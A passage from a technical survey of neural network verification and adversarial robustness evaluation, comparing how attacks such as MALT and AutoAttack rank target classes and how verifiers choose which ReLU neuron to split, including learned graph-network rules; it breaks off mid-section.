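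With the query split by class and the classes sorted, Neurify certified more images in several settings, such as 49 instead of 44 on the smallest network at radius 7. Wan and colleagues credit the sorting, which they think makes Neurify less likely to reach its refinement limit. But a certificate needs a proof for every remaining class, whatever the order. Splitting the query may matter more, because each call can handle a single class and may restart the refinement count.

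Verifiers still discard classes this way. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the 2026 documentation for using α,β-CROWN from MATLAB, describes a setting that removes classes a quick bound has already proved safe, before the slower tuning of slopes begins. The setting is off by default. The documentation lists no option for the order of the classes. Another option sets how many classes are tuned at once. Its default is 32, so all the classes in a ten-class query fit in one batch and their order doesn't matter.

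### The distance to the class boundary

A small change to the input can reach a low-scoring class if that class's score rises quickly as the input changes. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) accounts for this by dividing the score gap by how quickly it can close.

The formula comes from the linear case. Let the score of class k be s(x, k) = w_k·x + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights, one per input coordinate. For the correct class c and a target t, adding a change z to the input gives the margin

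m(x + z, t) = m(x, t) − (w_t − w_c)·z.

The target draws level when (w_t − w_c)·z equals m(x, t). Among all changes of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as w_t − w_c makes this product largest, and the product is then the length of z times the length of w_t − w_c. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

d_t = m(x, t) / ‖w_t − w_c‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length, also called the ℓ2 norm.

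Suppose one class trails by 1 with a norm of 2, and another trails by 3 with a norm of 10. Their distances are 1/2 = 0.5 and 3/10 = 0.3. The second class is nearer despite its lower score, so MALT attacks it first.

For a neural network, MALT replaces w_t and w_c with the gradients of the two scores at the original input, which list how fast each score changes with each input coordinate. It computes the distance for the 100 highest-scoring classes, then runs targeted APGD on the nearest nine, closest first, until one attack succeeds. Limiting the calculation to 100 classes seems to make little difference, since Melamed and colleagues got the same robust accuracy with all 1,000 classes on one ImageNet network.

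The gradients describe the network only at the original input, so the ranking is reliable only if they stay similar on the way to an adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues proved that they do for a two-layer network, under assumptions that include data lying in a low-dimensional subspace and an activation function smoother than ReLU. They also measured the gradients of two larger networks along paths away from test images. The gradients barely changed in random directions but changed more in the direction an attack would take.

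### How much of MALT's speedup comes from the ranking

Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine networks from RobustBench. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Data set | Networks | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Change with MALT, percentage points | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 36.88% to 42.67% | 0 to −0.07 | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet | 5 | 56.52% to 59.90% | −0.02 to −0.06 | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

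MALT succeeded on every image on which AutoAttack did, plus a few more: at most seven out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and three out of 5,000 on ImageNet. For two of the ImageNet images, the classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by score, so AutoAttack never tried them. Because APGD is partly random, Melamed and colleagues counted a gain on CIFAR-100 only if the successful class was outside the nine that AutoAttack tries.

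The speedup has a different source. Melamed and colleagues count the network passes each attack needs on an image that resists all the attacks. They assume that a forward pass, which computes the scores, takes about as long as a backward pass, which computes a gradient.

| Attack | Target classes | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD without a target | – | 100 | 100 | 200 |
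| Targeted APGD | 9 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change | 9 | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | – | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| **All of AutoAttack** | | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |
| **MALT** | 9 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

MALT needs slightly more passes than AutoAttack's targeted APGD, because it computes 100 gradients for the ranking and then runs the same attack nine times. It is faster than the full AutoAttack because it leaves out the other three attacks, one of which, Square Attack, accounts for more than half of AutoAttack's passes.

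Melamed and colleagues argue that better targeting makes the other attacks unnecessary, but Croce and Hein's results suggest that those attacks added little on many networks even with the old ranking. On two CIFAR-100 networks, targeted APGD alone left robust accuracies of 28.48% and 18.98%, compared with 28.42% and 18.95% for all of AutoAttack. On an ImageNet network, it left 27.7%, compared with 27.6%. A user who ran only targeted APGD would have saved about as much time as with MALT and overestimated robust accuracy by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. MALT's ranking removes that error, which matters mainly to someone who needs to succeed on every input where AutoAttack does.

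Gao and colleagues saved even more time by ranking the classes by score. Their attack on the top three classes used 20 steps per class instead of 100 and took about 3% of AutoAttack's time on a CIFAR-10 network. In a related test, it left a robust accuracy of 46.69%, compared with 46.43% for AutoAttack.

Other researchers save time without changing the ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that left out part of AutoAttack, used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and cut the steps from 100 to 40. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a stronger single attack based on the gap between class probabilities and builds small sets of attacks around it.

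Leaving out the other attacks is risky when a network's gradients are misleading. On one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy was 32.34% under targeted APGD, 20.44% under Square Attack and 18.50% under the full set. Square Attack was also the best or joint best of the four on all nine MNIST networks. MALT would probably do badly on a network with misleading gradients, since it uses gradients both to rank the classes and to attack them. Its ranking also cannot make up for a weaker attack. When Melamed and colleagues combined the ranking with FAB on an ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 60.64%, compared with 59.84% for MALT with APGD and 59.90% for AutoAttack.

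MALT's speedup is also larger on images that resist attack, unlike the gains from a good order. AutoAttack stops at its first success, so only resistant images go through all four attacks. Resistant images made up about three quarters of the correctly classified images on ImageNet and just over half on CIFAR-100, which is consistent with the larger speedup on ImageNet. But MALT is faster on a resistant image only because it stops searching sooner, which does not help certify that the image is robust.

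The ranking itself has an effect, though the comparison that isolates it covers only one ImageNet network. Melamed and colleagues ran targeted APGD on that network with both rankings. Targeting MALT's first choice succeeded more often than targeting the class with the highest score, and MALT's nine choices together succeeded on more images.

### A formula for one kind of distance, tested on another

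MALT's formula measures distance by Euclidean length, but the tests let every pixel change by up to ε, which is an ℓ∞ limit. In the linear case, the most that such a change can reduce the margin is ε times ‖w_t − w_c‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The smallest ε that reaches the boundary is therefore

m(x, t) / ‖w_t − w_c‖₁.

The two formulas can rank classes differently. Take an input with four pixels and two target classes:

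| Class | Gap | Gradient difference | ℓ2 norm | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 norm | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| B | 4 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.2 |

MALT would attack A first, although B is nearer in the ℓ∞ norm that the tests use. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel at once, so a class is easier to reach when its gradient difference is spread over many pixels.

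For an image with n input values, the ℓ1 norm can be anywhere from one to √n times the ℓ2 norm, and √n is about 388 for the ImageNet images. If this ratio is similar for all classes, both formulas give the same order. MALT's results suggest that its order is good enough in practice, but they don't show that the ℓ2 norm is the best choice. The ℓ1 version would need no extra passes through the network, since it uses the same gradients.

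### Predictors trained on past results

None of these three rankings uses a model trained on earlier queries. No published verifier or attack appears to train a model to predict an input's vulnerable class, either from past results or by active learning during the run. Among recent methods, Tariolle and Yger's comes closest, because it uses the first steps of an attack to pick the target. But it only chooses the leading class at that point and carries no information over to the next image.

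Some work predicts which classes are generally confused with each other. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) starts from the hypothesis that an attack will change an image's predicted class to the nearest other class. It assigns each wrong class a probability that falls with its distance from the correct one, so the prediction is the same for every image of a class. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses pretrained language and vision-language models to measure how similar class names are in meaning, and chooses targets by that similarity. The method is meant to standardise how researchers choose targets for benchmarks, and the models were not trained on the outcomes of attacks.

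A trained predictor could improve little on the existing class rankings in an attack. The top three classes by score account for about 99% of successes in Gao and colleagues' tests, and MALT added at most seven images in 10,000. A failed attack takes the same number of passes for every class, so ranking by chance of success is already close to the best order.

A verifier could benefit more, because one class may take seconds to settle and another may take hours. The best order ranks classes by their chance of success divided by the time they take, and none of the three rankings estimates that time. Past runs would supply the training data, since each can record the class, the result and the time taken. Ordering would save time only on queries with enough classes for order to matter and an adversarial example that a quick attack missed. At α,β-CROWN's default batch size, an ImageNet query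 in which no class has dropped out needs 32 batches, and a predictor could decide which to run first.

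## Formulas and simulations for choosing the neuron to split

After choosing a target class, a verifier usually has to decide which of possibly thousands of unstable neurons to split. An early split that barely tightens the bounds nearly doubles the remaining work, because both halves are about as hard as the original problem.

### Strong branching

The most thorough rule is strong branching, which comes from integer programming. It simulates a split on each unstable neuron, computes a lower bound for each half, and keeps the best split. A certificate must cover both halves, so a common score for a split is the smaller of the two bounds.

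This takes far too long on most networks. Bunel and colleagues report that a linear-programming solver needed more than two seconds to compute a single bound on a network with 4,804 ReLU neurons. If a tenth of those neurons were unstable, choosing one split would take about 960 bounds, which would use more than half of the one-hour limit for each query. Practical rules therefore replace the simulation with a formula or simulate only a few neurons.

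### Polarity

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, looked for splits that produce two halves of similar difficulty. If an unstable neuron's incoming sum lies between l and u, its polarity is

p = (l + u)/(u − l),

which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when the range is symmetric around zero. If p is close to 1, the "off" half leaves the neuron little room and is probably easy, but the "on" half is nearly as hard as the original. The rule picks the neuron with polarity closest to 0 among the first 5% of unstable neurons, counting from the input, because more of the network depends on early neurons.

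Wu and colleagues illustrate the value of balanced splits with two examples. One split gives halves that take 10 and 300 seconds to solve, and the other gives halves that take 150 and 160. Both total 310 seconds, but two processors working in parallel finish the second pair in 160 seconds instead of 300.

Polarity takes almost no time to compute, since the verifier already has l and u. But it doesn't depend on the property the verifier is trying to prove. In Swisa and Katz's two-neuron network, the polarities are 0 and −1/3, so the rule splits the first neuron, which is the worse choice for proving that the output cannot reach 0.3.

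A verifier can also use the sign of the polarity to choose which half to search first. Wu and colleagues start with the "on" half if the polarity is positive, because they expect the wider range to be more likely to contain a counterexample. Adding this rule to their verifier raised the number of queries falsified from 101 to 105 and the number certified from 458 to 461, out of 680.

### Pseudo-Impact

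Pseudo-Impact learns during the run which neurons are most useful to split. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) introduced it for Marabou, an open-source verifier, along with a new way to search for counterexamples. The search measures how far a solution of the relaxed problem is from satisfying the exact ReLU functions. For a neuron with incoming sum z and relaxed output v, the error is the smaller of v and v − z. If the errors of all neurons add up to zero, the solution is a real counterexample.

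To reduce the total, the search assumes a state for every neuron, finds the lowest total under that assumption, then flips the state of one randomly chosen neuron and solves again. Each flip changes the total by some amount Δ. Marabou keeps a running average for the flipped neuron,

PI ← 0.5·PI + 0.5·Δ,

and, when it has to split, picks the neuron with the highest average. This takes almost no extra time because the search solves these problems anyway. The averages start at zero and are unreliable until the search has flipped enough neurons, so Marabou uses a fixed rule for the first few levels of splits, which are the ones that matter most.

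Pseudo-Impact solved 730 of 990 queries, and a polarity-based rule with the same search solved 711. Pseudo-Impact solved 11 more on networks that guide aircraft along a taxiway, but five fewer on one of the MNIST networks. Running both in parallel solved 742. Swisa and Katz's figures imply the opposite ranking on ACAS Xu, since Pseudo-Impact took more than twice as long as Polarity on the robustness queries.

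### BaBSR

To estimate how much a split would raise the lower bound, BaBSR uses two quantities for each unstable neuron. One is w, the rate at which the lower bound falls as the neuron's output rises. The other is

h = −u·l/(u − l),

the height of the relaxation's triangle at z = 0, where the gap between its upper edge and the real ReLU is widest. If the neuron has no bias (the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum), its score is

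h · max(w, 0).

A neuron with negative w scores zero because the bound then depends on the triangle's lower edge, not its upper one. For a neuron with bias b, Bunel and colleagues add a term for how the split would change the bias's contribution. With r = u/(u − l), the full score is

| min(r·w·b, (r − 1)·w·b) + h·max(w, 0) |.

In the two-neuron network, the first neuron scores zero because it can only lower the output, which helps the proof. The second raises the output one for one and has h = 2/3, so it scores 2/3, which is exactly how far the relaxation overshoots. BaBSR therefore splits the second neuron, which is the better choice.

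One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all neurons. The formula is fast because it ignores how a split on one neuron changes the bounds on others. If two neurons have nearly the same incoming sum, fixing the state of one almost fixes the state of the other, but the score doesn't count this benefit. On small networks that Bunel and colleagues built with highly correlated neurons, BaBSR was among the slower ReLU-splitting methods.

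The score may also become less useful as the search goes on. On a reduced MNIST network, BaBSR was well ahead of an exact optimisation solver on easy queries but slightly behind on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the rough estimates stop being informative after many splits. On the full-sized network, computing bounds took so long that the search could make at most a tenth as many splits, and BaBSR stayed ahead throughout.

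### Filtered Smart Branching

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) introduced Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. At each split, the verifier takes these steps:

1. Score every unstable neuron with a revised BaBSR formula, which favours splits that improve both halves rather than just one.
2. In each layer, keep the neuron with the highest revised score and the one with the highest value of h · max(w, 0).
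3. Simulate a split on each of these candidates and compute a fast lower bound for both halves.
4. Split the candidate whose worse half has the highest bound.

The largest ReLU network in the comparison below has 6,756 neurons in five layers. FSB simulates splitting at most ten of them, which takes 20 fast bounds, while strong branching could need more than 13,000. De Palma and colleagues found that choosing splits took negligible time compared with bounding the resulting subproblems, for which their verifier used a slower and tighter method.

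They tested the revised formula on its own and as part of FSB, using 100 CIFAR-10 queries per network. The averages count a timeout as one hour.

| Network | Rule | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 823 s | 146,700 | 20 |
| Base | Revised formula | 704 s | 125,989 | 17 |
| Base | FSB | 546 s | 85,434 | 12 |
| Wide | BaBSR | 524 s | 67,496 | 11 |
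| Wide | Revised formula | 300 s | 38,477 | 6 |
| Wide | FSB | 247 s | 20,324 | 6 |
| Deep | BaBSR | 234 s | 15,443 | 4 |
| Deep | Revised formula | 256 s | 13,573 | 4 |
| Deep | FSB | 32 s | 1,702 | 0 |

On the Wide network, most of the saving came from the revised formula. On the Deep network, the whole sevenfold speedup came from the simulation. The revised formula alone was slower than BaBSR on that network, because it tends to split neurons in early layers and the verifier then has to update more bounds.

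The queries may exaggerate FSB's lead. The data set's creators chose the size of each allowed change to make the query reasonably hard for BaBSR, which could make any other rule look better.

### Lookahead branching

FSB looks one split ahead, so it can miss a neuron that pays off only after a second split. Davis and colleagues tested a two-level version in Marabou and α,β-CROWN:

1. Shortlist ten neurons by polarity in Marabou, or fifteen by BaBSR in α,β-CROWN.
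2. Simulate a split on each candidate and update the bounds in both halves.
3. In each half, let a faster rule choose a second neuron, and simulate that split too.
4. Score the four resulting subproblems, combine the scores, and split the candidate with the best total.

Each candidate needs six bound updates, compared with two in FSB. To limit the extra work, Davis and colleagues use lookahead only for the top five levels of splits in Marabou and the first five rounds in α,β-CROWN. After that, the verifier returns to its usual rule.

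In Marabou, the score depends on how many unstable neurons each half fixes in one state. If a split fixes a neurons in one half and b in the other, its balance score is

a·b/(a + b + 1).

A split that fixes 9 neurons in one branch and 1 in the other scores 9/11 (about 0.8). Fixing 5 in each branch scores 25/11 (about 2.3), although the total is the same, and fixing 10 and 0 scores 0. With two levels of splits, Marabou first applies the formula to the second splits, then combines the two results with the same formula. The version in α,β-CROWN scores a split by improvements in the bounds instead of the number of fixed neurons, and it gives the second level half weight.

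Simulating a split can also simplify the query, even if the verifier never makes that split. Suppose Marabou simulates a split on one neuron and finds that another neuron must be on in both halves. The two halves cover the whole subproblem, so Marabou can immediately fix the second neuron as on. This did not change the number of queries solved on either of two benchmarks, but on one of them it cut the average time from 148 to 115 seconds. Davis and colleagues left this step out of α,β-CROWN because its bounds do not always become tighter after a split, which makes the step unsafe.

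### How much lookahead saves

The table gives the number of queries that Marabou solved within 30 minutes. NAP queries cover regions defined by which neurons are on or off, and NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems. The MNIST networks differ in number of layers and neurons per layer.

| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-Impact | Pseudo-Impact with lookahead |
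|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 × 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The largest gain, from 30 to 47 solved queries on NAP, is the source of the "57% more solved instances" in the abstract, but it depends heavily on the settings. When Davis and colleagues varied what appears to be the number of levels with lookahead, Marabou solved 47 queries with five levels but only 36 with one, four, six or eight. Doubling the shortlist to 20 neurons reduced the total to 39. Every setting beat BaBSR alone, so lookahead helps on NAP, but 47 is close to a best case. Over all 2,000 MNIST queries, lookahead added 19 solved queries with BaBSR and ten with Pseudo-Impact.

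Two individual queries show when the extra work pays off:

| Query from | Time without lookahead | Time with lookahead | Part spent on lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 0.22 s | 2.48 s | 2.17 s |
| NN4Sys | 537.62 s | 66.14 s | 7.01 s |

On the easy query, Marabou took ten times as long to plan the first splits as it had taken to solve the whole problem. On the hard query, seven seconds of planning saved almost eight minutes. α,β-CROWN avoids the worst of this overhead by first running an attack and a verifier that does not split, which together remove many of the easy queries.

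The baseline in α,β-CROWN was also stronger, since FSB already simulates one split. Davis and colleagues looked separately at certified queries that had needed branching, on six image networks. Lookahead solved 413 and FSB 411, with average speedups of 15% to 24%. The mean time per network fell by 8% to 22%. Including queries that needed no branching and those with counterexamples, lookahead solved 619 and FSB 617, so both additional solutions were proofs. One round of lookahead solved as many queries as five or ten rounds.

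### Using the false alarm to choose a split

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) starts from the particular input that stopped the proof, whereas the other rules rank neurons by how much they matter across the whole subproblem.

Bound propagation gives a linear formula that lies below the margin everywhere in the allowed region. If the formula's lowest value is negative, the proof fails. The lowest point is easy to find by setting each input coordinate to its lower limit if its weight in the formula is positive and to its upper limit if the weight is negative. If the real network's margin at this point is not negative, the point is a false alarm, and the rule selects the neuron most responsible for it.

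Let z* be a neuron's incoming sum at the false alarm. The directional relaxation gap is the distance there between the triangle's upper edge and the real ReLU:

g = u(z* − l)/(u − l) − max(z*, 0).

The neuron's score is g · max(w, 0), where w is again the rate at which the bound falls as the neuron's output rises. This is essentially BaBSR's score for a neuron without bias, except that it uses the gap at the false alarm, g, instead of the widest gap, h. The two gaps are equal when z* = 0.

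Li and colleagues give an example with two equally influential neurons. Neuron A's incoming sum ranges from −2 to 18 and equals 8 at the false alarm, and neuron B's ranges from −4 to 4 and equals 0. The gaps are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the new rule splits B, while a rule that chooses the wider range would split A. BaBSR also splits B, because h is 1.8 for A and 2 for B, so the example does not distinguish it from the new rule. Their choices would differ if the false alarm had A at 0 and B at 2. The gaps would then be 1.8 and 1, so the new rule would split A, while BaBSR would still split B.

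The rule leaves out gaps at the triangle's lower edge because α,β-CROWN can already reduce those by tuning the slope α, whereas only a split can tighten the upper edge. When Li and colleagues counted both gaps, the average number of branches on the Base network rose from 578 to 43,855 among queries that both versions solved.

They compared the rule with BaBSR and FSB in α,β-CROWN on one MNIST network and the three CIFAR-10 networks that De Palma and colleagues used.

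| Network | Mean time, BaBSR | Mean time, directional rule | Mean time, FSB | Median time, BaBSR | Median time, directional rule | Median time, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 9.80 s | 7.07 s | 10.27 s | 8.12 s | 7.04 s | 10.29 s |
| Wide | 25.18 s | 30.90 s | 19.61 s | 4.39 s | 3.04 s | 3.43 s |
| Base | 40.66 s | 29.37 s | 26.11 s | 3.93 s | 3.61 s | 4.37 s |
| MNIST | 8.53 s | 9.64 s | 8.40 s | 0.62 s | 0.62 s | 0.72 s |

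The directional rule had the lowest median time on all three CIFAR-10 networks, but FSB had the lowest mean time on Wide and Base, where it also had slightly fewer timeouts. This suggests that the directional rule is better on typical queries and FSB on the hardest ones.

The rule failed most clearly on the Wide network, where it needed 58% more branches than BaBSR on average. It was at least as fast on 93% of the queries, but a few queries led to enormous searches that raised the average. On the MNIST network, most queries needed no splits, so the added calculations made the verifier slightly slower.

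On the Deep network, the average number of branches fell from 1,699 with BaBSR to 8, while FSB needed 6. The time saved over BaBSR was less than three seconds per query, so a few difficult queries probably account for most of BaBSR's branches.

Li and colleagues also tested replacing the gap g with the relaxation's intercept, which for the upper edge is the height h that BaBSR uses. The average number of branches rose from 8 to 11,385 on Deep and from 52,884 to 96,097 on Wide, so measuring the gap at the false alarm helped on both networks. But BaBSR itself needed only 33,533 branches on Wide, perhaps because its formula also accounts for biases.

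Davis and colleagues' procedure could use the directional score to choose its shortlist. This would combine information about the current false alarm with a simulation of later splits. They suggest that a model trained to choose neurons could produce the shortlist instead.

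## Learning which neuron to split

Strong branching chooses good splits but may need thousands of bound computations for each one. A model trained on examples of these choices can make similar ones in a fraction of a second. This approach, called imitation learning, has the same limits as strong branching, which evaluates only one split ahead. In reinforcement learning, the model instead chooses its own splits during training and is penalized when they lead to a long search. Researchers have tried both approaches in neural network verification.

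### The verified network as a graph

In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a graph neural network to copy strong branching. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node of its input graph and repeatedly updates each list using the lists of neighbouring nodes.

*Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) took the same approach to integer programming. Its learned rule could outperform the default rule of the open-source solver SCIP and also worked on larger problems than those used in training. The method uses a graph that links variables to constraints, and it updates all the constraints at once. Lu and Kumar object that this makes poor use of a neural network's layers, so they use the network being verified as the graph. Each input, each ReLU neuron and the output becomes a node, and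 each connection becomes an edge labelled with its weight. Swisa and Katz's two-neuron network, for instance, would become a graph with five nodes.

Most of a node's features come from bounds that the verifier has already computed. For a neuron, they are

- the limits l and u of its incoming sum, and its bias;
- the height h of the relaxation's triangle, which BaBSR also uses;
- its values before and after the ReLU at the lowest point of the relaxed problem;
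- its dual values, which measure how much the bound would change if a constraint of the relaxation were slightly looser.

Each node's list has 64 numbers, which all start at zero. The model then chooses a neuron in four steps:

1. Go through the layers from input to output. For each neuron, add up the lists of the previous layer, weighted by the network's own weights. Multiply the sum by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge, and keep a second copy multiplied by one minus that slope. Small trained networks combine both copies with the neuron's features to give its new list.
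2. Go back from output to input in the same way, using the lists of the next layer and giving more weight to features with large dual values.
3. Repeat both passes once.
4. Compute a score from each unstable neuron's list and split the neuron with the highest score.

The forward pass follows the order in which a verifier computes bounds, since a neuron's range depends on the layers before it. The model also uses a backward pass because a split changes the relaxation in later layers. In the two-neuron network, the second neuron's incoming sum ranges from −2 to 1, so the slope is 1/3. The model would subtract the list for x2 from the list for x1 and keep two copies of the result, one multiplied by 1/3 and the other by 2/3.

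All neurons share the same small trained networks, so the number of trained parameters does not depend on the size of the network being verified. A model trained on a small network can therefore run on a larger one.

### Training examples

To rank the possible splits of a subproblem, Lu and Kumar measure how far each one moves the bound towards a proof. Let b be the subproblem's lower bound, which is negative, and let b₁ and b₂ be the bounds of the two halves. The relative improvement is

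m = (min(b₁, 0) + min(b₂, 0) − 2b) / (−2b).

It is 0 if neither bound rises and 1 if the split proves both halves. Bounds above zero count as zero because a proved half needs no further improvement.

The earlier query was whether the two-neuron network's output can reach 0.3. The relaxation allows outputs up to 2/3, so b is 0.3 − 2/3, or about −0.37. Splitting the first neuron proves one half and leaves the other with a bound of −0.2, so m = 0.73. Splitting the second neuron proves both halves, so m = 1.

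The model does not have to predict m itself. Lu and Kumar sort the neurons into ten classes by m and compare pairs from different classes. If the better neuron has score s and the worse one s′, the loss for the pair is

max(0, 1 − (s − s′)),

which disappears once the better neuron leads by at least 1. Pairs within a class do not count, because many splits are about equally good and learning to rank them could do harm.

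The training queries came from 565 CIFAR-10 images, each with a randomly chosen target class. A typical subproblem had about 1,300 unstable neurons, too many to simulate every split, so Lu and Kumar simulated about 140. They chose some neurons that BaBSR rated highly and others at random, covering at least 5% of each layer. On a quarter of the queries that BaBSR could solve in time, they ran the whole search with strong branching. On the others, they split up to ten times with a fast rule, recorded one strong-branching decision, and repeated this to collect examples from different stages of the search.

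The dataset had 17,958 training examples and 5,923 validation examples. The model chose correctly on 83% of the validation examples, where any of several near-equal choices counted as correct.

It is less clear how long the data took to produce, because the published figures conflict. Lu and Kumar give about 200 seconds per example, or roughly 1,300 hours of processor time in total. *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar, 2021), an extended version of the same work, repeats the 200-second figure but also reports that generating the data took less than 24 hours on ten processors, or at most 240 processor hours. Training the model took another six hours.

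### Recovering from a poor choice

A poor split tends to lead to more poor splits, because the two halves often have nearly the same features as their parent and the model is likely to make the same mistake in both. Lu and Kumar therefore compute m after each split. If it is below 0.2, the verifier also tries BaBSR's choice and keeps whichever split improved the bound more.

On average, the verifier kept the model's choice in 93% to 96% of decisions on the three test networks. It did so less often in some difficult cases, including one query where 65% of the splits came from BaBSR.

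These corrections can also improve the model while the verifier works on the query, which Lu and Kumar call online learning. When BaBSR's choice beats the model's, fine-tuning raises the score of BaBSR's neuron relative to the one the model picked. Lu and Kumar take one small gradient step, and only after the model has made the same mistake at least twice.

### Harder queries and larger networks

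Lu and Kumar trained their model on queries about the Base network, most of which BaBSR could solve within 800 seconds. They tested it on new queries of that kind, on harder ones, and on the larger Wide and Deep networks. "Medium" queries took BaBSR between 800 and 2,400 seconds, and "hard" ones took longer or timed out. De Palma and colleagues later used the same three networks to test FSB.

| Queries | Number | Mean time, BaBSR | Mean time, learned rule | Mean time, with fine-tuning | Time saved without fine-tuning | Branches saved without fine-tuning |
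|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 467 | 545 s | 273 s | 209 s | 50% | 51% |
| Base, medium | 773 | 1,370 s | 592 s | 556 s | 57% | 58% |
| Base, hard | 426 | 3,128 s | 1,577 s | 1,369 s | 50% | 60% |
| Wide | 300 | 4,137 s | 2,368 s | 2,179 s | 43% | 54% |
| Deep | 250 | 4,016 s | 2,309 s | 2,220 s | 43% | 50% |

The saving was at least as large on harder queries, and most of it remained on networks with about twice as many neurons. The share of hard queries that timed out fell from 41% to 22%, and to 18% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped on average, but the fine-tuned model was faster than the original on only 60% of the Base queries.

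Reducing the number of branches saved time because computing each bound took much longer than choosing which neuron to split. The verifier's linear-programming solver took 1.1 seconds per bound on Base and 9.6 on Deep, while the model took 0.02 to 0.08 seconds per choice.

Nearly all the savings are in proofs. Lu and Kumar used BaBSR to find the largest radius at which it could still certify each image, and added only some timed-out queries that were probably also true. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about finding adversarial examples faster. Choosing the radii with BaBSR may also favour any other rule over BaBSR, as it may have done for FSB.

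The learned rule saved an average of 835 seconds per Base query. If generating the data took 240 processor hours, the time saved would equal the time spent on data generation and training after about 1,060 queries. If each example took 200 seconds to generate, that would take about 5,700 queries. The test set had 1,666 Base queries.

Some of the model's advantage came from the linear-programming solver's output. When Lu and Kumar removed the relaxed solution and the dual values from the features, the model had only bounds to work with. It still saved time over BaBSR, but the saving fell from 58% to 46% on a sample of hard queries and from 37% to 19% on easy queries.

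### A second model for the bounds

Jaeckle and colleagues kept the model that chooses which neuron to split and trained a second graph network to compute bounds. Swisa and Katz describe this work as guiding "node selection" and contrast it with their own method, which learns the splitting rule. But Jaeckle and colleagues' first model also chooses the neuron to split.

The second model adjusts the dual variables, which act as penalties for violating the relaxation's constraints. Any values of these variables give a safe lower bound, and better values give a tighter one. The model outputs a direction in which to change them 100 times per bound, compared with 500 steps for a standard gradient method. A bad direction can only loosen the bound. If the new bound does not improve enough on the parent's, the verifier switches to the standard method for that subproblem and everything below it.

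The table separates the effects of the two models, with a one-hour timeout.

| Splitting rule | Bounds | Mean time, Base | Mean time, Wide | Mean time, Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Linear-programming solver | 1,588 s | 2,918 s | 3,007 s |
| Learned | Linear-programming solver | 753 s | 1,818 s | 1,967 s |
| BaBSR | Standard gradient method | 277 s | 624 s | 242 s |
| BaBSR | Learned | 220 s | 514 s | 215 s |
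| Learned | Learned | 131 s | 269 s | 76 s |

The largest speedup came from replacing the linear-programming solver with the standard gradient method, which required no learning and made the verifier almost six times as fast on Base. The learned splitting rule roughly doubled its speed. Part of the sixfold gain comes from hardware, since the gradient method ran on a graphics processor while the solver used a single processor core per query.

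With learned bounds, learned splits still saved 40% on Base, 48% on Wide and 65% on Deep compared with BaBSR. But the splitting model's own running time matters more once bounds are fast. On the easy Base queries, learned splits reduced the number of subproblems by 58% but the time by only 21%. Jaeckle and colleagues' appendix gives slightly different figures for the same comparison, with the combined method slower on easy queries, taking 50.6 seconds rather than 46.7. On hard queries, both sets of figures show a saving of more than 40%.

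### Why the leading verifiers use other rules

Once bounds became fast enough to compute, simulating splits worked about as well as learning to imitate strong branching. In Lu and Kumar's experiments, strong branching had to solve a linear program for each half of each candidate split, so a model that avoided this work was valuable. FSB instead uses fast bounds to simulate a short list of splits. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* describes it as "strongly competitive" with Lu and Kumar's rule, without the need for training.

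α,β-CROWN has followed the second route, with FSB for ReLU networks. For other functions it has GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, built around a formula that uses existing linear bounds as a shortcut for estimating the effect of a split. Since none of the leading tools appears to use a trained rule, graph networks that copy strong branching are mostly of historical interest, although their results remain the best evidence on how well a learned splitting rule transfers.

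### Learning from the size of the search

Swisa and Katz's more recent rule, which runs in Marabou, uses reinforcement learning. It penalises a split according to how much searching follows it, whereas imitation copies strong branching, which prefers the split that raises the bounds most straight away.

Reinforcement learning describes a task by states, actions and rewards. Here they are:

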